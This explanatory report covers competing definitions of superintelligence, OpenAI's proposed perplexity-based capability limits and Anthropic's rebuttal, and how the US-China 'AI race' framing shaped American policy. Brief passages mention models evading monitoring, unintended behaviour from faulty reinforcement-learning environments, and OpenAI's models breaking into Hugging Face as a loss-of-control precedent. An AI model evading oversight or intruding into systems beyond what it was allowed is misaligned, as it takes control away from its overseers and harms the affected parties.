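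The difference matters because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a score of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

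Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman applied the idea to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable it becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

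Perplexity has a more basic weakness, which is that it includes no comparison with people. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score places a person within a human population, while perplexity only ranks models against each other. Adding people to the ranking would not help much. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted text better than their human volunteers, so by that measure machines overtook people before ChatGPT existed. Researchers would still have to work out how far a model with a given score surpasses humans, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

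Comparing labs is also hard. Models read text in tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Suppose one model reads "harbour" as a single token with a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Both give the word the same probability, but the first model's perplexity per token is 16 and the second's is 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them appear much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and measuring per letter instead of per token would do it. Agreeing on the test text is harder, because each lab currently uses its own.

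### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He is eager to develop shared measures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis of a limit. The greatest is that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results.

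Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's older models, which Anthropic scored on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
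| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so perplexity barely changed while capabilities improved greatly.

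凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes two further objections from Kaplan. A lab could evade the limit at almost no cost by altering its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

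A perplexity limit might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the leading labs' private models behave similarly, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

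Kaplan suggests tracking three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His figures are a strong argument against relying on perplexity alone, though Pachocki had not proposed that. These three measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to standardise, and publishing them will still not show how far a lab's model is above human level.

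### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Companies often add an adjective that changes what superintelligence means. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He described an AI for every person that would know its owner well and help with the owner's goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses. He wrote that rivals, by contrast, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

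Zuckerberg's distinction is about who controls the technology, while Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it can do. A helpful assistant in a pair of glasses could be personal without outperforming anyone. If such assistants were superintelligent, the word "personal" would obscure conflicts between their users, since two people may want the same job or house and their assistants cannot both succeed.

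Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He means very advanced AI that always serves people, works within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems. One of his main examples is a medical system with expert-level diagnosis. That system would not be a superintelligence in Good's or Bostrom's sense, because it lacks breadth, and on the DeepMind grid it would be in the narrow column with AlphaFold. Suleyman chose this narrowness deliberately because he considers systems with unlimited scope and high autonomy dangerous. He is therefore using the term for an alternative to what Good and Bostrom described.

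OpenAI has a goal much like Meta's but uses the term AGI. It aims to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and to build an automated AI researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The automated researcher is closer to Good's idea, since he expected machines to overtake people by designing better machines.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

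On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The main federal definition, from a 2020 act, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so the new name also applies to a program that recommends films.

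Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on the same day. Altman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the labs agreed to establish standards and best practices for the safety of their systems, and he thinks a discussion about perplexity could help. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover how companies manage the AI they build now and do not depend on anyone deciding whether a system has surpassed humanity.

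The new name makes political claims easy to misread. An official who says that America leads the world in Super Intelligence may mean only that it has the best chips and chatbots, which evidence from 2026 could support. But a listener who knows Bostrom's definition will think the official means machines that outthink everyone.

### A call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, uses "superintelligence" in its older sense. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. Signatories include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

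The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A prohibition using this definition would not cover current chatbots, specialised tools such as AlphaFold and Suleyman's medical system, or AGI that only matched people. But it would cover development as well as release, so a lab would have to stop before it had the forbidden system to test. DeepMind's continuum does not mark the point at which research would become forbidden, so regulators would need a substitute, such as a limit on compute or on measured ability, which the statement does not include.

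The same institute set a more concrete threshold in its March 2023 letter, which asked labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter named a specific system, though people could still dispute what counted as "more powerful". A threshold tied to one model also becomes outdated quickly, whereas the 2025 wording could stay in use for decades.

The statement has considerable public support, at least in the United States. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, report that 64% of Americans in its polling thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding, and they cite 2023 polling in which about 60% supported the six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

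These figures are good evidence that Americans want caution, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law. "Not until it is safe" is an easy condition to accept when a question mentions no drawbacks, and support might fall if the question added that China would continue or that new medicines would arrive later. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage" to China. A poll also cannot show whether a moratorium could serve a government's own interest, which is a question of strategy.

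### Present harms and future machines

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence draws attention from harm that AI already causes. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of a godlike machine turns questions about corporate accountability, surveillance and workers' rights into abstract puzzles about control. Officials discussing extinction are not discussing, for example, warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates. He thinks company leaders benefit because warning of catastrophe makes them look like indispensable guardians who need huge investment and little regulation.

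He finds the same priorities in law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but its strongest obligations applied to very large models and future systems. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks.

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains in more detail how this could happen. Governments have limited time and staff, so work on hypothetical systems can displace work on current ones. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which largely exempted the products companies were already selling. Fear of superintelligence could also justify costly measures, such as licences for training advanced models, that would burden small firms and open-source developers more than large companies.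 Once AI becomes a matter for security councils, civil rights groups are left out of the discussion.

O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts have held up less well than his political ones. He wrote that the scientific discoveries credited to AI belonged to the scientists who had reformulated old problems for it, and that continued progress from data and compute was far from guaranteed. Since then, AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. O'Sullivan calls superintelligence theoretical, and it still is, but the loss of control that people fear from it has had a small precedent since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Investigating that incident addresses both a present harm and a future risk.

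The best-known test of the claim about attention went against the critics. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. However, the experiments measured public opinion, while O'Sullivan and O'Shaughnessy are mainly concerned with governments, where ministers' time and agencies' budgets can't be spent on two things at once.

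Not everyone who uses the word "superintelligence" does so for profit. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and he and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on the leading labs' most ambitious project. Suspicion of a profit motive is better founded when the labs write the rules themselves. Outsiders cannot calculate the perplexity of an unreleased model, so a limit of the kind OpenAI proposes would depend on the companies' own figures unless independent auditors had access to the models.

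## What "AI supremacy" means and how a lead is measured

AI supremacy, unlike superintelligence, describes a country's position relative to other countries, so no test of a model can establish it. People use the term to mean military superiority, economic dominance, control of the technology stack that other countries depend on, or reaching AGI or superintelligence first. The stack consists of the layers behind an AI service, from chips and data centers to models and applications. A country could achieve one kind of supremacy without the others, and a policy that helps with one may hinder another.

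### Four kinds of supremacy

Military superiority would mean that a country could defeat or coerce a rival because its forces had better AI, for example by crippling the rival's command systems. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, wants to pursue it quickly and expects military AI to be a race in which "speed wins" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Relative strength is zero-sum, since one side can only become more likely to win a war if the other becomes less likely to. But both sides can become more secure at once, for example through an agreement that makes a nuclear war, which both would lose, less likely. It is hard to know which side is ahead until they fight.

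Economic supremacy would mean earning the largest share of the wealth that AI creates. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the US Senate, has warned that if America falls behind on AI it will fall behind "everywhere", listing the economy first. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares the economic contest to securing oil and the military one to building nuclear weapons. One country can gain share only if others lose it, but all of them can grow richer. If AI raises one country's income from 100 to 150 and another's from 100 to 120, the second country's share of the total falls from 50% to 44%, even though its people are 20% richer.

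A country would control the stack if other countries relied so heavily on its chips, data centers or models that it could overcharge them, write their rules or cut them off. Vice President JD Vance worried that the United States could become dependent on China in this way, with Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A dependent country may still get cheap and useful technology from the arrangement.

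Of the meanings of "AI supremacy", only being first to AGI or superintelligence could be achieved on a particular date. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes and questions a belief in Washington that whoever gets there first "wins a permanent strategic advantage". If the first country gained what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for complete world domination, every other country would lose. Otherwise, the second country to reach AGI would just get it a few months later.

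These aims call for opposite policies. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best models and chips, while one that wanted to dominate the market would sell them as widely as possible. AI Frontiers finds that the two aims conflict in American decisions on export controls. A large sale of chips to Southeast Asia, for instance, increases the American share of the market but also the risk that some of the chips end up in China.

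*The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) defines AI supremacy as a state's "greatest relative ability" to manage the whole chain from basic research to commercial products, military uses and influence over how AI crosses borders. This breadth is useful because a country can be excellent at research and poor at getting the results into factories, which a comparison of the best models alone would miss. But "greatest relative" means that some state always has supremacy, even if it is ahead by only a week. The definition therefore describes leadership, whereas supremacy in the stronger sense requires a lead large enough to set terms for others.

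### Winning as market share

In 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI czar, gave an unusually specific definition of victory. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had, say, 80% of the world market in five years, "it means we won". If Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment, had that share, he said, America would have done something "very, very wrong". CIO Dive reports that he wanted the American technology stack to become the world's standard, which he thought would require better innovation, the most infrastructure and the biggest "ecosystem", roughly the community of firms that build on the technology.

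Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share". He meant the share of chips, models and applications together, which Axios notes is hard to calculate. Suppose a Kenyan company downloads a free Chinese model, runs it on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data center and sells the resulting app to farmers. American companies receive all the revenue from chips and computing, while the Chinese developer earns nothing from its model. America is therefore ahead of China if share is measured by revenue, but behind if it is measured by whose model the farmers use.

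The United States is already well past Sacks's 80% by revenue in at least one comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, revenue understates the reach of Chinese labs because many of their models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them without paying the maker.

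A high share also does not guarantee control, because customers may be able to switch suppliers. Washington has very little leverage over a business that can replace an American model with a Chinese one in an afternoon, but a great deal over a country whose data centers all run on chips it can't replace. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure*, therefore argues that America will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure that AI models run on.

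Not all of that infrastructure is American, though, so the "American stack" depends partly on alliances. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing those chips, and the first Trump administration had to lobby the Dutch government to keep one of them out of China.

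### Sovereignty, the aim of the middle powers

Most countries can't hope for AI supremacy and want the more modest goal of AI sovereignty. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, defines this as an attempt by nations to control their own AI stack. Unlike supremacy, which only one country can hold, sovereignty is possible for any number of countries at once and doesn't require leading the world in anything.

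The countries most interested are the middle powers, a term AI Frontiers uses as shorthand for the G20 without the United States and China. Segal's list includes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. These countries hope to become strong in some part of the AI stack, such as energy or chips, so that they depend less on the United States and China. Segal warns that the big AI firms are also a risk, because they could cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules.

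How middle powers can protect themselves depends on which kind of supremacy the great powers pursue. In a militarised contest, AI Frontiers expects middle powers to need a patron, and to earn its trust by guarding chips and models as carefully as NATO allies guard nuclear secrets. In a commercial contest, they only need something to sell, because a country with money can buy AI from either side. The choice is hardest if America restricts access to the best models while China gives away slightly worse ones, because a country that took the free models could regret it if the restricted ones turned out to be essential.

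The United Arab Emirates has already faced a version of this choice. Carchidi and Soliman describe how American officials wanted to draw the country away from Chinese technology through commercial ties, such as a partnership between Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi firm G42, while also controlling what technology it could receive. The two companies eventually scaled back their plans.

Segal doubts that sovereignty is "more than a pipe dream" if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. The forecasts support his doubt about sovereignty over the full stack. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, China 15% and all other countries 11%, leaving more than two thirds for the United States. Partial sovereignty is much more achievable. If a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers,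 no supplier can switch the model off, even if the government imported every chip.

### Who is ahead?

The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI | United States | 72% of what the world has added since 2022, against about 10% for China (Epoch AI, October 2026) |
| AI chips | United States, with Taiwanese factories | Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (Epoch AI) |
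| Best models | United States | China roughly six to nine months behind |
| Open-weight models | China | the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the world's best when it came out in June 2026; downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% during 2025 |
| Talent | split | America attracts the best researchers; China trains close to half of them (Segal) |
| Electricity | China | generates more than twice as much as the United States |
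| AI revenue | United States | six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's total (Epoch AI) |
| Business adoption | disputed | national surveys are hard to compare |
| Industrial robots | China | installs more than half of the world's new ones |

America's advantage in computing power is the largest in the table. One of Huawei's main AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the biggest in the world. The share for China may be somewhat too low because Epoch AI bases it on customs records, which don't reliably capture smuggled chips. In April, Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total. Chinese labs also rent computing power abroad, so a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

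Figures for downloads and robots need similar care. The DeepSeek download figure, from the American standards agency NIST, shows rapid growth from a low base, not a share of the world market. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, also gives China the lead in robots, but most industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and need no advanced AI. They matter because a country with many automated factories has more places to use AI.

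Adoption is the least certain measure. Carchidi and Soliman count quick deployment among China's core strengths, and their examples from 2024 include 500 driverless taxis in Wuhan. China looks weaker in the revenue figures, but those leave out every company that uses a free model.

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary because people measure it in different units. According to Caixin Global, the AI Index puts the top Chinese model 2.7% behind the top American one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. Other analysts measure the gap in months, which makes it look much larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 about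 eight months behind in spring 2026, though it was cheaper to run than a comparable small American model on five of seven tests.

A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can describe the same two models, because many tests are now too easy to separate them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
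| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The last of these is a private test, which developers cannot prepare for. An average would show near-parity if the tests were easy but not if they were hard. Overall, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier.

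Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, shows how much one model's results can vary between tests. In July 2026 it became the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking for coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes Sacks calling this "concerning". Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore matched the best American models for web design but trailed them in a skill that matters to militaries.

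These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow came from an internal model stronger than any the company had released. The true gap may therefore be larger than the published one, unless Chinese labs are also holding back systems.

The gap can also change quickly. By June, Sacks put America's lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives one reason. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the time between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas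 computing power. A lead in chips can therefore turn into a lead in models, so the measures in the table are not independent.

### Is it a race?

Critics of the race framing say that competition over AI lacks three features of a race: a finish line, a prize for reaching it first, and runners who all want that prize.

Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with the space race, which had an obvious end when an American planted a flag on the Moon. Military AI has no such endpoint, because each side can always improve its weapons. They argue that a country could "win" for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They add that anyone who wants that should say so openly. AGI is also a poor finish line because, as Asia Times complains, its definition keeps shifting. Sacks's target has a number and a deadline, but the deadline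 is arbitrary, since an American share of 80% in 2030 could fall to 50% by 2035.

Coming first may also bring little advantage, because a leader's discoveries can speed up its rivals too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese labs extracted more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

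Arbel and Tokson also do not expect an early lead to lock in customers. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the first company to grow large. AI models have few such network effects, and users switch when something cheaper or better appears.

Their case is stronger for models than for hardware. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including the lead in extreme ultraviolet machines, which print advanced chips and are part of the AI stack. A country could therefore lose its lead in models within months and keep its lead in chips for many years, which is close to what the table shows.

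Several writers question whether countries are competing for the same prize. Colin Kahl's *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are following different paths to leadership. The policy analyst Micah Musser, whom Carchidi and Soliman cite, noted in 2023 that chatbots matter less to an economy built on manufacturing than to one built on professional services, and concluded that people should stop calling the competition a race. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* keeps the metaphor but counts at least five races. It puts the United States narrowly ahead in the race towards AGI and in a less secure position in the others, which include bringing AI into the economy and the armed forces. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, also rejects the idea that all states are advancing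 along the same path.

Carchidi and Soliman reply that the competition is real even if national conditions differ. Two companies with different strategies can still take each other's customers. A lead can also matter without a finish line if it helps the leader get further ahead. RAND has published a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary lead in technology into a lasting limit on what a rival can do. Suppose one country's labs earn $10 billion and another's earn $1 billion, and both spend half of it on chips. The leader adds ten times as much computing power that year, builds better models and attracts more customers. The cycle weakens if customers prefer cheap copies, or if the other country's government pays for its labs' chips.

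Arbel and Tokson accept part of this. They call an American lead "worth having", but say it is no different in kind from a lead in any other global industry, so regulators should still weigh costs and benefits as usual. The remaining disagreement is over how much a country could do with its lead before others caught up.

The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* compares AI with the atomic bomb. It quotes the writer Dan Wang, who sees no "clear end point or a shiny medal for first place" and expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, just as other countries followed America to the bomb. Sam Roggeveen, the article's author, replies that being first mattered enormously in 1945, since the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. He is less sure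 that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. In his view, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will outclass even nuclear weapons and whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival.

The length of the lead matters too. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, which is about a seventh as long as the American nuclear lead.

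## How the race with China became an argument in American politics

American companies and politicians described a race with China long before anyone measured a seven-month gap between the two countries' models. Since 2017 they have cited the race to justify increasing military budgets, keeping chips out of China, selling chips almost everywhere else, and blocking AI rules at home.

### From Putin's remark to a national commission

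The debate's most famous line came from Russian President Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, in an online lesson for the start of the school year, he told students that whoever became the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected audience at more than a million schoolchildren. Putin also argued against AI supremacy. According to Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), he said that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations.

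*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces Americans' fear of losing the race to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials the same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

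In 2018 Congress made the race an official concern by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its final report appeared in March 2021. In the report's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that the country must "win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

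The commission was less hostile to China than these lines imply. NSCAI's *Final Report* used the phrase "race for AI supremacy" but said this race was unlike the race to the Moon. In the South China Morning Post, Klein quoted the commission's view that America could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". Schmidt and Work even wanted countries to race together towards goals such as new vaccines.

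Several of the fifteen commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from the spending. Safra Catz ran Oracle and Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* notes that two others, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

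### Keeping chips from China

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The year before, the NSCAI had recommended tighter controls on the equipment. The Commerce Department justified the new rules mainly by citing the military uses of advanced computing, but some officials were also thinking about AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of AI turned into a concern that China might reach AGI first and use it as a strategic tool.

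Few people in Washington had thought much about AGI until OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls. According to Transformer, policy circles then came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. If all of that is true, slowing China by even a year or two could decide the contest, and lost chip sales matter little by comparison. *The Geopolitical Chessboard* (Zero Shot Press, 2026) quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, describing the policy in December 2023: "We cannot let China get these chips. Period."

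The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress, went further in November 2024. The first recommendation in its annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI, with multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission described AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

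The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent than the commission intended. The scientists who started it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was reasonable in 1939, but the Americans learned only late in the war that the German effort was far behind.

### Selling the American technology stack

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks cited the model as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

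In July the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In an epigraph, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan proposes to remove regulations, approve data centers faster, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. It barely discusses China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts three substantive references, while the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, counts two and complains that the plan lacks "geopolitical perspective".

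Biden's officials had tried to win the race by denying China chips, whereas Trump's wanted to win it by getting the rest of the world to use American ones. One reason for the change was a different view of how soon AGI would arrive. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who measured success by market share, said that expecting AGI soon had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not close, banning chip sales to China gives up customers and encourages China to make its own chips. Sacks argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware.

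Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had reached "the profitability limits of hardware controls" and were looking for foreign markets. In May 2025 Trump signed large chip deals in the Middle East. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) described this as a move from containing China to building a bloc of countries around American technology.

The reversal was never complete. In the same month as the Middle East deals, Washington also banned Huawei's Ascend AI chips worldwide, and in November 2026 it restricted the overseas computing power that Chinese labs such as Moonshot rely on. Both administrations agreed that America had to beat China, but they disagreed about how soon AGI would come and how quickly China could replace American chips, two questions that calling the competition a race does not settle.

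In the autumn of 2026 Trump changed his tone on the dangers of AI but kept the comparison with China. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. He was accepting limits on AI but making competition with China the test of how strict they could be. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

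### Who promoted the framing

The most detailed account of the industry's role is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the paper. It is a documentary history, based on public material such as advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and company submissions, and it follows how the argument changed with what each company wanted. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes many similar statements. These examples come from the two accounts:

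| Speaker | Argument about the race | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | America would "fall behind Chinese competitors" | no tight limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | faster adoption of AI by the military |
| Campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | a California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | defeat of the bill, which required safety tests |
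| OpenAI, 2025 | China's ruling party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | relief from state laws and from copyright limits on training data |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" | tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" | looser chip controls |

OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. In its own submission, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which is friendlier to regulation than most of its rivals, urged the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

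The examples show that companies used the argument but not how often it worked. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost. In 2025 supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The AI Now Institute finds the same argument in earlier campaigns against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. Those bills had other powerful opponents, so it is hard to say how much the argument contributed to their failure.

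*Yellow Techno-Peril*, a study by Kerry McInerney in the journal *Big Data & Society*, examines the language itself. McInerney set up daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI privacy", added the relevant articles, mostly from American media, to an AI Now Institute timeline that begins in 2017, and read them closely. The timeline shows the language starting with technology leaders such as Schmidt and spreading to politicians and official bodies.

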